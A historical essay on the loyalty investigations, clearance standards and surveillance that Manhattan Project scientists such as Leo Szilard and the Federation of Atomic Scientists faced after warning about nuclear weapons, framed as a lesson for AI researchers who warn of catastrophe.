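# Loyalty pressure on atomic scientists who warned about nuclear weapons, and its lessons for AI researchers

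## The atomic scientists' warnings and the rules for judging loyalty

The Manhattan Project was the secret US program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Some of its scientists objected to parts of the work during the project, and many more spoke publicly after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Over the next decade, federal investigators opened files on a number of these scientists, and congressional committees publicly accused some of them. Agencies also withdrew security clearances, the official permission to see secret information that physicists needed to work on weapons or advise the government about them.

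Loyalty pressure is any investigation, accusation, loss of access or threat that makes a person's allegiance the issue when they speak on policy. The atomic scientists faced it at a time when Soviet spies had taken bomb designs out of the project, so the officials who applied it had a serious case. AI researchers who warn of catastrophe while states compete can face the same kind of pressure, and the atomic cases left a long record of what happened to the scientists.

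### What the scientists warned of

The laws of physics could not be kept secret, so any country with good physicists, heavy industry and some uranium could repeat what the United States had done. The atomic scientists therefore warned that the American monopoly would last a few years at most. After that, a rival would have its own bombs, and each side would have a reason to build faster than the other. No one could promise a defense, either. Shooting down a tenth of the attacking bombers might wear out a conventional air campaign, but one aircraft that got through with an atomic bomb could destroy a city. A committee under the physicist James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory put much of this to the War Department in June 1945, a month before the first test.

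The scientists wanted civilians to run atomic energy in the United States, and then an international authority to control it everywhere. Congress gave the American program to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over in 1947. *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, Physics World's review of Jessica Wang's 1999 history of American scientists and anticommunism, credits the Federation of Atomic Scientists with a large part in winning civilian control. Project veterans had formed the group in 1945. International control failed at the United Nations, where the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms.

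A disagreement about what there was to steal underlay the conflict. According to the same review, politicians widely believed the Soviet Union might steal "atomic secrets", while no serious scientist accepted so simple a picture. Each view was partly right. Foreign physicists could work out the principle of the bomb themselves, but a spy could save them time by supplying tested designs and production methods.

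Section 10 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* addressed both views. It barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that enforceable international safeguards existed, but the next clause called for free exchange of scientific ideas and criticism. The section defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, except what the AEC decided was safe to publish. A physicist's calculation in this field was therefore secret as soon as it was written down, even if no official had marked it secret. Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could bring death or life imprisonment, but only if a jury recommended that sentence. If the person only had reason to believe that the disclosure would benefit a foreign nation, the maximum was ten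 years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

### What Soviet spies took, and when officials learned of it

The Manhattan Project's leaders assumed that Germany, Japan and even the Soviet Union would eventually learn of the program and try to spy on it, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center. But Leslie Groves, the general in charge, ranked speed above everything else and weighed each doubtful recruit's likely contribution against the danger. On that basis, he cleared J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, in July 1943, despite knowing of his Communist associations.

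The first public proof of atomic spying came from Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945. His defection exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who went to prison in 1946. When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act that summer, its members knew that the Soviet Union had had at least one source among the Allied atomic scientists, but they did not know about the spying at Los Alamos.

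That knowledge came in pieces:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had passed over detailed information on the plutonium bomb. He confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test.
- David Greenglass, an Army machinist at the laboratory, had given sketches of its explosive lenses to a Soviet courier. FBI agents arrested him in June 1950.
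- Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, had begun passing information in 1944. FBI agents questioned him in 1951, he admitted nothing, and prosecutors never charged him. The public learned of his part only in the 1990s.

Hall's case depended on Venona, the Army's project to decode Soviet intelligence messages. Its codebreakers read the first messages in 1946. A spy inside the codebreaking agency alerted Moscow early on. The American public did not learn of the project until the 1980s, so a few officials had evidence they could not show to a loyalty board, a jury or the scientists who complained of persecution.

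These facts partly support the security officials. Fuchs had been a Communist in Germany and Greenglass had belonged to the Young Communist League, so officials had some reason to ask about scientists' political associations. But all three men had left Los Alamos before President Truman set up the federal loyalty program in March 1947. Even if a program for screening American civil servants had existed during the war, it would have missed Fuchs, who came under a British clearance, and Greenglass, who was a soldier.

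### The course of a loyalty case

Executive Order 9835, which Truman signed on March 21, 1947, created the first comprehensive loyalty program for federal employees. The order, which the Truman Library publishes in full, required every case to begin with a name check. Agencies sent the names of all their employees to the FBI, which checked them against its records. For applicants, the search also covered military intelligence, local police, schools, former employers, and the files of the House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC), which publicly investigated alleged Communists.

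Most people never heard of the check. Derogatory information meant anything that counted against the person, including an unproven report. If the check found any, an applicant got a full field investigation, and an employee got whatever further inquiry the agency thought advisable. In a full field investigation, investigators questioned people who had known the subject. By early 1954 a check that found nothing cost the government about $5, and a full field investigation cost about $230.

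An agency that decided to proceed had to send the employee written charges, and could suspend the employee at once. The charges had to be as specific as the agency thought security allowed. The employee could answer in writing and ask for a hearing before a board of at least three people from the same agency, and could bring a lawyer, witnesses and affidavits. An employee who lost could appeal to the head of the agency, and then to the Civil Service Commission's Loyalty Review Board, whose recommendation was advisory.

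The Review Board conducted a "post-audit" of every State Department decision involving loyalty, whether or not it favored the employee. The Board could take over a case that the employee had already won, hear it again and recommend the opposite outcome.

The secrecy of informants' names mattered more than any of these steps. Truman's order let the FBI withhold the names of confidential informants even from the agency judging the case, as long as it described them well enough for the agency to weigh their reports and stated in writing that secrecy was essential. Officials wanted this secrecy because an informant inside the Communist Party was useless once the Party knew the name. But an employee who did not know who had accused him could not show that the accuser bore a grudge or had confused him with someone else. Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reported that Attorney General Tom Clark's early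 count of FBI cases included 44 employees who merely shared a name with a suspect. In *The Federal Loyalty Program* (1961), the political scientist Felix Rackow found that board members themselves often did not know who had made the original complaint.

A second kind of evidence was membership in organizations that the Attorney General considered totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. He sent a list of them to the Review Board, which passed it to every department. He gave the organizations neither notice nor a hearing. The Veterans Administration's *Employee Loyalty Program*, a circular to its staff, combined the designations of November 1947 and May 1948; its list begins with Japanese societies such as the Black Dragon Society. In a statement that Teaching American History reprints, Truman denied that membership in a listed group meant automatic dismissal. His order did make membership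 just one thing that a board might consider, but Rackow judges that guilt by association took hold in practice.

Most atomic scientists went through a separate process. Many worked for universities and companies under AEC contracts, outside the executive orders, and were judged on whether they should have access to restricted data. When a file raised doubts, AEC officials could resolve them in an informal interview or send the case to a regional Personnel Security Board, with a further review in Washington. The *AEC Criteria for Determining Eligibility for Personnel Security Clearance* date from January 1949, and the agency issued a list of what counted as substantially derogatory information in November 1950. Under a March 1949 rule described in an NRC document, AEC officials would consider a foreigner only if the job was essential and no available citizen had comparable skills.

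### Four standards and one invented file

The wording of the rules changed three times in seven years, and under each version officials were supposed to do something different when they were unsure.

| Rule | What officials had to find | Effect of a doubt they could not resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 (access to restricted data) | That access "will not endanger the common defense or security" | No access |
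| Executive Order 9835, 1947 | "Reasonable grounds" for belief that the person is disloyal | Employee stays |
| Executive Order 10241, 1951 | "A reasonable doubt" as to the person's loyalty | Employee goes |
| Executive Order 10450, 1953 | That employment is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security" | Employee goes |

Daniel Marsh, a hypothetical physicist, works in a federal laboratory. In 1944 he gave money to the Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee, which the Attorney General later put on his list of subversive organizations. His brother is a Communist. An informant whom the FBI will not name says Marsh attended a Party meeting in 1940, which Marsh denies. He also left a short job off his employment form. Nobody accuses him of giving away secrets. Since the war he has made speeches supporting international control of the bomb.

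Under the 1947 order, a board needs positive grounds to believe that Marsh is disloyal. It may treat the donation as a sign of sympathy with a listed group. The evidence about his brother and the form has little bearing on his allegiance, and the informant's report is one unseen person's word against his. A board that applied the order as written would probably keep him.

*Amending Executive Order No. 9835* (Truman, 1951) replaced that one sentence on April 28, 1951, and left the rest of the order unchanged. The board now needs only a reasonable doubt about Marsh's loyalty. He cannot cross-examine the informant or prove where he was on an evening eleven years earlier. The report was too weak to show disloyalty under the 1947 rule, but it is strong enough to leave a doubt, so he can lose his job on the same evidence.

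State Department boards cleared John S. Service, a career diplomat, in 1945, 1946, 1947 and 1949. The Loyalty Review Board then reviewed his case under the stricter wording and found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty, and the Secretary of State discharged him. Rackow uses the case to show how the change of standard could affect an employee. He attributes the change to conservatives in Congress and the Korean War. It also came fifteen months after Fuchs confessed.

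President Eisenhower's order of April 27, 1953, *Security Requirements for Government Employment*, meant that officials no longer had to discuss Marsh's loyalty. The head of the agency had to ensure that keeping him was clearly consistent with national security. Relevant information now included espionage, drunkenness, "sexual perversion", mental illness, deliberate omissions from forms, and any fact suggesting that someone could put pressure on the employee. The job missing from Marsh's form might count as an omission, and someone might use his brother to put pressure on him. An official who thought Marsh was loyal could still dismiss him as a security risk, meaning a person likely to endanger secrets whether or not he was disloyal.

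An earlier clearance would not protect a scientist either. Eisenhower told agencies to review every employee who had undergone a full field investigation under Truman's order, and to decide the case again if the old standard had been easier. He also closed the Loyalty Review Board to new appeals, which left the final decision to the agency. A scientists' committee that the American Institute of Physics (AIP) quoted in 1953 was fairly hopeful about the order. It saw an apparent effort to clear up the confusion of the old system, though it noted that the agency head was now the final judge.

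Suppose, finally, that Marsh worked for a university laboratory under an AEC contract. The Atomic Energy Act required the FBI to report on his "character, associations, and loyalty", and the AEC could give him access to restricted data only after determining that this would not endanger the country, so doubt counted against him from the start. In form, this rule is much closer to Eisenhower's test than to Truman's. Congress wrote it in 1946, so contractors' scientists lived under this kind of rule about seven years before the civil service as a whole did. Congress softened the change by letting people the Army had already cleared keep their access while the FBI investigated them.

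The outcomes in Marsh's case follow from the wording, but real boards were less predictable. *Security Report Urges Revamping of U.S. Program* reported a complaint from Loyd Wright, who chaired a federal commission that studied the programs in 1957, that departments had reached opposite findings about the same people's loyalty. Rackow thought that even Truman's original order put too much of the burden on the accused, because the informants were hidden.

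None of the four texts lists speeches like Marsh's among its grounds, and no rule made it an offense to want international control. The speeches could still harm him indirectly, through the organizations that arranged them and the people who shared the platform. Both executive orders also listed acting in another government's interest in preference to that of the United States, and an unfriendly official could stretch that phrase to cover supporting a policy that Moscow also favored.

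### How many people the programs removed

From 1947 to 1956, more than five million federal workers went through screening, agencies dismissed about 2,700, and about 12,000 resigned, according to an estimate in a book edited by Richard Kirkendall and quoted in the Truman Library's *Truman's Loyalty Program*. That is about one dismissal per 1,850 people screened. The Week's *Removing ‘the enemy within’* adds that the program involved 25,000 in-depth investigations and did not uncover a single spy. Supporters could answer that screening was meant to deter spies from applying, which arrest counts can't measure. Even so, codebreaking and confessions, rather than loyalty screening, exposed the Los Alamos spies.

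Resignations outnumbered dismissals from early on. In Clark's count, 2,110,521 employees had passed without question and 6,344 had needed an FBI investigation; boards had judged 59 disloyal, while 883 had resigned before a hearing. The Press' *Loyalty Boards in U.S* (1951) gives totals of 308 dismissed and 3,103 resigned under investigation by the end of April 1951. These figures don't show why people resigned. Some may have had good reason to fear a hearing, while others may have lacked the money or the will to go through one, or found a better job.

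Eisenhower's program produced larger totals that are harder to interpret. In *Security Requirements for Government Employment*, Lay (1954) sent the National Security Council a confidential Civil Service Commission report on the order's first seven months, May 28 to December 31, 1953. According to the report, agencies had removed 1,086 people, and 1,400 had resigned with unfavorable information in their files. Only 33 of those removed had had a hearing. The Commission warned that this was a poor measure of the program, since many people resign once they learn what is in their file.

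According to the report, 492 of those 2,486 files contained information about subversion. Rackow, working from published testimony, gives the figure as 429. He also says that 2,727 people in total were removed or resigned, but he reached that number by adding categories that overlap. The Commission had told agencies to count a file under every heading that applied, so 2,486 is the better headcount.

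Republican leaders nonetheless spoke as if all the employees counted as security risks were Communists. The Air Force's chief security officer, Fred Ayer, told reporters in 1955 that he would bet as many as 95 percent of the removals credited to his service were for ordinary unsuitability. According to a later official count cited in Today in Civil Liberties History, 8,008 "security risks" left federal employment, 5,912 of them for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

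Atomic workers do not belong in these totals. A New York City bar committee, which Rackow quotes, put the AEC's separate program at about 80,000 people in 1956, compared with 2.3 million under Eisenhower's order. The AEC figure covered the agency's own staff and those contractors' employees who had access to secrets. Between January 1949 and June 1951, one contractor, Holmes & Narver, obtained about 2,900 "Q" clearances and 4,100 lesser "P" approvals for its workers. About 1,500 other cases ended with neither a clearance nor a formal denial, because the applicant withdrew, failed a medical examination or was no longer available. A count of denials alone would therefore leave out anyone who withdrew because he expected to be denied.

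### What the courts changed

Judges at first let the program stand. In *Bailey v. Richardson* (1950), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of an employee who had never learned who accused her, reasoning that a government job was a privilege the President could withdraw. The Supreme Court split evenly in 1951, which left the ruling in place. That same year, the Court allowed organizations on the Attorney General's list to sue over their designation, but their members did not gain the right to challenge the list in their own cases.

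The Supreme Court began to side with dismissed employees in 1955, but on narrow grounds. Agency boards had cleared John Peters, a physician in the Public Health Service, twice, once under each of Truman's standards. The Loyalty Review Board then reopened his case on its own initiative and had him removed. In *Peters v. Hobby* the justices held that Truman's order gave the Board no power to do this, but they did not rule on the use of secret informants. Eisenhower had already abolished the Board, so the decision did little for employees in later cases.

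*Cole v. Young* (1956) went further, holding that the 1950 statute on summary dismissals, which Eisenhower had extended to the whole government, applied only to positions affecting national security. The case involved an employee of the Department of Health, Education and Welfare who had lost his job over alleged Communist associates and attendance at meetings of listed groups. The ruling freed many clerks and inspectors from the summary procedure but did not protect weapons physicists, whose positions were clearly sensitive.

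The ruling closest to the atomic scientists' situation was *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene, an engineer and executive at a Navy contractor, lost his clearance and his job because of statements by informants he never got to question. The Court held that neither Congress nor the President had authorized the Defense Department to deprive a man of his livelihood in this way. It did not decide whether they could explicitly authorize it. Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order that gave contractors' employees a right to cross-examine their accusers, with exceptions for confidential informants.

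## Leo Szilard under surveillance

Army officers treated Leo Szilard's opinions as a security problem more than four years before Truman's loyalty order. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In 1939 he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. By 1942 he was working at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which was developing reactors to make plutonium. General Groves took charge of the project that September and met Szilard on October 5. Later that month, Groves drafted a letter asking for Szilard's internment.

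### The internment draft and the agents who followed him

Szilard thought the Army was running the project badly and said so. He objected above all to compartmentalization, the rule that people could discuss only what their own jobs required. The civilian scientists in charge found him difficult too. In October 1942 Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, tried to move him out of it, then worried that he would simply leave.

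*The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein, 2015) reproduces a draft letter to the Attorney General, dated October 28, 1942, which Groves wrote for the Secretary of War to sign. In it, Groves said that the project would have to do without Szilard, described him as an enemy alien, and requested his internment until the war ended. Szilard did not become an American citizen until 1943, so the description had a legal basis. But Groves did not accuse him in the draft of leaking anything or of contact with an enemy.

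Nobody sent the letter. The Department of Energy's official biography, *Leo Szilard*, credits a hasty telegram from Compton. Szilard's biographer William Lanouette says instead, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014), that Groves took his request to the Secretary of War's office, which refused it on Compton's advice. In both accounts, Szilard stayed free because a senior colleague intervened, and he had no hearing.

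Groves instead had Army counterintelligence agents tail Szilard, including on a trip to Washington in 1943. Gene Dannen, who has published many Szilard documents, says in a comment on Wellerstein's article that agents also searched Szilard's rooms without warrants, read his mail and monitored his calls. In June 1943 security officials recommended ending the surveillance, but Groves ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results", arguing that one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass vital information. He would not disregard Szilard until he was certain that Szilard was completely reliable.

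Groves was right that a spy needed very few contacts. Greenglass did serious damage with some sketches and a courier. But if three months without a suspicious contact proved nothing, neither would a year, so Szilard could never have cleared himself by this standard. Groves did not apply the same standard to Oppenheimer, whom he cleared a month later despite Oppenheimer's Communist associations.

Groves deeply distrusted Szilard but kept him on the project. He wrote in June 1945 that he had retained Szilard, at a large salary, "solely for security reasons", and told a Time reporter the next year that he would have let him go "except we didn't trust him loose." Vannevar Bush, who directed the uranium work before the Army did, had explained the reasoning in a February 1942 letter to Navy security officers. When there was doubt about a scientist, Bush often preferred to hire him and put him under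 oath, since otherwise he would be "entirely without control".

The payroll history does not fit this account very well. The Army took Szilard off the payroll during a dispute in 1943 and early 1944 over his chain reaction patent, and he kept working unpaid until it agreed to cover his expenses. According to Dannen, Groves had told him to give up the patent rights or leave. Groves also had prejudices unrelated to security. In the same 1946 interview, he compared Szilard unfavorably with Eugene Wigner and Enrico Fermi, whom he called quiet, modest and "not Jewish".

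### The warnings of 1945

Szilard had not always opposed using the bomb. In January 1944 he urged Bush to speed up the work, arguing that the public would not accept the sacrifices peace required unless it had seen atomic weapons used in the war. By the spring of 1945 he expected Germany to lose and feared that bombing Japan would start an arms race with the Soviet Union. He wrote a memorandum on international control in March, and Einstein gave him a letter of introduction to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died on April 12 before they could meet.

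Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who would shortly become Secretary of State. Szilard and the chemist Harold Urey visited Byrnes in Spartanburg, South Carolina, on May 28. Szilard did not know that Byrnes was also Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, the group advising on the bomb's use. In Lanouette's account, Byrnes argued for using it because Congress would demand to know what the project had done with $2 billion, and because the bomb would make the Soviet Union "more manageable" in Eastern Europe. He thought it naive to expect Soviet cooperation on control. Szilard's warning had reached someone with influence over the decision, but it failed because Byrnes saw the effect on Moscow that Szilard feared as an advantage.

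Two weeks later, on June 11, Szilard and six Chicago colleagues signed the Franck Report. James Franck, who chaired the committee, had worked on poison gas for Germany in the First World War. Eugene Rabinowitch was the report's main writer, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), which he later helped found. The Franck Report predicted that an unannounced attack on Japan would make an arms race unavoidable. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area first, to keep international control possible.

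The report's signers did not rule out every use of the bomb. American Diplomacy's *false dissenters* (2001) criticizes later abridged reprints for omitting the passages that made the report's opposition to an attack conditional. The Interim Committee's scientific advisers, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, rejected the proposal for a demonstration. They could not think of one likely to end the war, and they gave weight to the American lives that immediate use might save.

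Szilard then wrote a petition. The first version, dated July 3, asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". He sent copies to colleagues at Los Alamos and at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, with a covering letter. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) admitted that the petition might have little chance of changing events, but he wanted a large number of scientists on record as opposing the bomb's use on moral grounds. He wrote that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though those Germans would have risked their lives and liberty, while the project's scientists risked only the "displeasure" of some of the people in charge.

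Szilard softened the wording after several colleagues objected to it. The final text, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), accepted that atomic attacks might be effective and that circumstances might force the country to make them. It asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs in the war unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused. It also asked that, if Japan refused, Truman himself decide whether to use the bombs, in light of the petition's arguments and his other moral responsibilities.

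Some signers preferred other conditions, so officials in Washington received three different texts:

| Text | What it asked for | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| July 13 | Use only after an offer of acceptable surrender terms and a convincing warning, with the Allies sharing responsibility | 18 |
| July 17, Chicago | Use only after Japan had refused published terms; the President to weigh the moral questions | 70 |
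| Oak Ridge | A description and demonstration of the bomb, and time for Japan to consider, before unrestricted use | At least 67 |

These figures total 155, which is Lanouette's number. Howard Gest (2001), in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, found about 152 because he counted 67 signers in Chicago. Gest had signed at Oak Ridge as a young chemist, and decades later he went through the original sheets in the National Archives.

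The petition would probably have drawn more signatures if it had circulated freely. At Oak Ridge, military officials stopped the collection of signatures, saying the petition implied that a bomb was nearly ready. Their objection was reasonable, since the first test took place on July 16. At Los Alamos, Edward Teller decided not to circulate his copy. He later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Compartmentalization also limited the number of signatures, because many workers did not know what they were building.

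### Why Truman probably never saw it

Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House, but colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. He gave it to Compton on July 19. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols at Oak Ridge, who forwarded it to Groves on July 25. Groves's office delivered it to the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, on August 1, while Truman was still in Germany at the Potsdam conference. The United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6.

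Nichols recommended that the papers go to the President because he thought this would encourage scientists with political ideas to keep to proper channels. He also claimed that the papers as a whole supported the existing plans, and cited a poll of Chicago scientists. Fifteen percent favored whatever use of the bomb would be most effective militarily, and 46 percent favored a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Nichols later added these figures and reported that 61 percent favored using the bomb in a military setting. A 1960 article in U.S. News and World Report included the same 46 percent in the 72 percent it said wanted a demonstration first, in Japan or the United States.

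Captain Gordon Arneson, who kept the Interim Committee's records, explained in May 1946 why officials had decided that sending the petition to the White House would serve "no useful purpose". He said the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the advisory panel, and Truman was out of the country. Arneson described the petition as urging that the bomb not be used in the present war. His description was close to the July 3 draft but left out the conditions in the final text.

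Gest found no later comment by Truman or Stimson on the petition. He also found an envelope addressed to the President. Szilard had asked that only the person authorized to open Truman's mail open it, but somebody had torn it open, and it bore no receipt mark. Truman therefore probably never saw the petition, though it might not have changed his mind. He later told his adviser Clark Clifford that he had considered a demonstration and rejected it, and Gest thought the project had too much momentum by then. In his satirical story "My Trial as a War Criminal", Szilard mocked his own decision to use official channels by having a prosecutor tell him he should have known better.

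### Groves's search for evidence, and the secrecy stamp

On July 4, the date of Szilard's covering letter, Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what he and Szilard had discussed when they met in Washington in May 1943. Cherwell had employed Szilard at Oxford before the war. Groves told Cherwell that Szilard had not cooperated wholeheartedly on security, and said he was collecting the facts "to prevent any unjustified action". Dannen (1995), who published the letters, points out in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* that any mention of secret information at the 1943 meeting could have supported a charge under the Espionage Act.

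Cherwell's reply of July 12 gave Groves nothing to use against Szilard. Cherwell wrote that Szilard had talked mostly about preventing an arms race. When Cherwell raised a technical point from their Oxford work, Szilard had refused to discuss it because he was now working for the American government. Cherwell called his security "good to the point of brusqueness".

Groves may have had a reason for the letter that predated the petition. He had drawn up a memorandum on Szilard by June 1, four days after Szilard's visit to Byrnes and a month before the first draft of the petition. It described Szilard as untrustworthy and loyal only to himself. Groves already disliked Szilard's opinions when he went looking for a breach of secrecy, and Wellerstein concludes that he never found one.

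After Hiroshima, Szilard tried to publish the petition. According to Lanouette's interview, Groves stopped the journal Science from printing it and had the text stamped secret. Szilard thought it contained nothing secret and demanded a written explanation. By his own account, he received a three-page letter, also marked secret. The officer who wrote it said he could not know Groves's mind, but assumed the reason was that readers might infer there had been disagreement during the war that could have slowed the project. If the officer guessed correctly, the stamp protected the Army's reputation, since Japan had already surrendered and the world knew about the bomb.

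The restriction lasted more than a decade. Gest says the petition was declassified in September 1958, while Lanouette says 1961. Stamps on Szilard's covering letter may explain both dates, since they cite a Defense Department directive of September 1958 and are dated November 3, 1961. By then, atmospheric tests and ballistic missiles had long since made the choice described in the petition moot.

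### Why Szilard could keep speaking

Groves privately told Nichols not to renew Szilard's contract in 1946. Szilard then sought a job on peaceful uses of atomic energy at the new Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago but was rejected, which the Department of Energy history attributes largely to Groves's continuing influence. The University of Chicago made him a professor of biophysics the same year, and his research on bacteria required no clearance.

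Szilard helped defeat the May-Johnson bill, which would have left atomic energy under Army influence, and joined the campaign for civilian control. In the late 1940s he published an open letter to Stalin, proposing that the Soviet leader speak directly to the American people. As the argument over the hydrogen bomb became public, he warned radio listeners that such a weapon could be built with cobalt to spread lethal radioactivity around the world. In 1957 he took part in the first Pugwash conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in private.

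Five years later he founded the Council to Abolish War, soon renamed the Council for a Livable World. The Senate has to approve treaties, so the Council gathered donations for Senate candidates who favored arms control. Szilard preferred small states because campaigns there were cheaper. About $60,000 went to George McGovern's campaign in South Dakota.

Officials could easily have built a loyalty case from Szilard's past. In 1919 he and his brother had founded a socialist student association in Budapest, and the FBI kept watching him after the Second World War. But he was not a federal employee, and from 1946 he had no clearance for the AEC to withdraw. His university paid him, and he could no longer be interned as an enemy alien. His fame probably helped protect him too. But being outside the government also meant that he argued about weapons policy without access to secret information,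 and with much less influence than scientists who still advised the government.

### The other signers

Many signers had much less protection. Twenty of the 70 people on the Chicago petition were junior chemists, junior physicists or research assistants, and at least two were soldiers. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that few signers continued in the weapons industry, many because they could not get clearance and others because they had moral objections. But it names nobody in either group and gives no figures, so readers cannot tell how many signers officials shut out of weapons work.

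Dannen found two undated lists of the Chicago signers in the petition's Army file, which he thinks date from late 1945 and late 1946. They label each signer "Important" or "Not Important" and often record when the person left the project. In his notes to the petition, he infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. The labels suggest that someone was deciding which signers mattered. The departure dates are weaker evidence, because many wartime employees left after Japan's surrender, including people who had not signed the petition.

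Signing petitions could harm a scientist's chances of clearance. Bush's letter of February 1942 concerned Arthur Compton, whom Wellerstein notes the Navy would not clear because he had signed too many dubious petitions. Compton was important enough for Bush to overrule the Navy's doubts. After 1946, a junior chemist who needed access to restricted data had to satisfy the AEC under a rule that resolved doubts against him, and few junior chemists had a patron like Bush.

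About a dozen of the Chicago signers worked in biology or health and could build careers without working on weapons. Gest returned to graduate school in microbiology with a certificate from Stimson thanking him for helping to produce the bomb.

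## The Federation of Atomic Scientists and the Oak Ridge clearance cases

The petitions of July 1945 went through the Army in secret and probably never reached the President. After Hiroshima, scientists could take their case to Congress and the newspapers, and staff at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations to do so. For two months these groups kept quiet at the War Department's request. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) traces that request to Groves. On October 3, the department released the May-Johnson bill, which the scientists believed would give the military control of nuclear research and continue wartime secrecy. By October 31, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists.

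Most of them were young. Only six of the 23 delegates at the Federation's Washington office that November were 35 or older. A few well-known scientists took leading roles, including Harold Urey, who had gone with Szilard to see Byrnes, and Edward Condon, the physicist who ran the National Bureau of Standards. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Lawrence, the advisers who had rejected a demonstration of the bomb, already had influence with the government and stayed out. The Federation's members lacked that influence, so they gave lectures, wrote for magazines, spoke on the radio and lobbied Congress.

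This worked quickly, and by December the May-Johnson bill had almost no chance of passing. On December 20, 1945, Senator Brien McMahon, an ally of the scientists, introduced the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act the following August. Physics World attributes the victory to the scientists' willingness to organize public support and to insist, as experts, on a hearing. But Congress changed McMahon's bill as fear of the Soviet Union grew, and opponents portrayed scientists who disliked the changes as possible spies. The final act also made FBI checks a condition of access to restricted data, so the civilian agency that the Federation had helped create would have to decide whether to clear many of the Federation's members.

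### What the FBI recorded

The FBI had a file on the Federation by September 24, 1946. On that date, according to *A State of Rumor* (Wang, 2016), an official sent the Bureau's director, J. Edgar Hoover, a memorandum, and Hoover wrote a comment on it. Jessica Wang and other historians obtained the files through Freedom of Information Act requests, and she later gave her copies to the organization, by then long known as the Federation of American Scientists. *The Early FAS and the FBI*, by the Federation, describes their contents.

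In that account, the FBI relied on reports from people who attended Federation meetings, rather than tailing scientists as the Army had tailed Szilard. Censors have removed the names, so the informants may have been members or outsiders sent to list those present. They did not need much skill, because the Federation did not hide its activities.

The commander of the Office of Naval Research's San Francisco branch also had a Navy scientist join the local chapter, apparently against the scientist's wishes, and report on it. Hoover seems to have objected that the Navy was doing the FBI's job, since the file also contains a letter from the head of Naval Intelligence trying to calm him.

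Informants sometimes treated mere disagreement as suspicious. Willard Libby, a chemist who became an AEC commissioner in 1954, told an FBI agent that the Federation's newsletter seemed to oppose the government on several atomic energy questions. He asked whether the Attorney General had ever considered adding the Federation to his list of subversive organizations. Another informant described scientists at the National Bureau of Standards who worked with the National Committee for Atomic Information, the Federation's educational arm. He said they held similar opinions and often said things "on the fringe of pinkishness."

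In preparing an answer to Libby, an FBI official cited an earlier investigation that had failed to show that Communists dominated the Federation or that its policies were pro-Communist. The finding protected the Federation from the Attorney General's list, but the Bureau still had informants' reports on individual members, and every federal name check began with the Bureau's records. The Federation was therefore being generous when it joked in its account that the Bureau had turned out to be its friend.

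Suspicion also affected how the movement ran itself. In the summer of 1946, before Truman's loyalty order, the National Committee for Atomic Information fired its head, Daniel Melcher. Drueding concludes from FBI documents that its executive committee wanted to remove any possible Communist influence, though the committee gave other reasons. Members were later told in memos to separate political opinions carefully from scientific facts. This was sensible advice for speakers who wanted to be believed, but following it meant accepting their critics' view that scientists had authority only on technical questions, even though the Federation had won in 1946 by claiming broader authority.

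### Groves's letter and Thomas's articles

David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the AEC, took over many of the project's employees. On November 14, 1946, weeks before the handover, Groves wrote to him that the Army had cleared certain people despite "considerable doubt as to their character, associations, and absolute loyalty." Most had skills the project needed, and others had started work before investigators finished checking them. Now that the FBI would do the checking, Groves saw no reason why the AEC could not "eliminate" everyone with derogatory information. He named nobody but said the FBI knew who they were.

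Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, prints the letter and describes the exchange that followed. Lilienthal replied that Groves evidently had not thought these people a critical danger, since he had kept them on long after Hiroshima. Groves answered that removing people took time. Wellerstein reads the exchange as each man making sure the other would take the blame for any spy. Groves gave a different explanation in 1954. He said that Lilienthal wanted no advice from him, and that he had put the warning in writing to force Lilienthal to act "whether he wanted to do it or not."

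Groves had a reasonable argument. He had accepted risks to build the bomb before Germany could, and by late 1946 the AEC had time to find people with cleaner records. But the letter did not identify any new misconduct. Scientists whom the Army had trusted to design the bomb could lose their careers over facts it had known, or failed to check, when it hired them.

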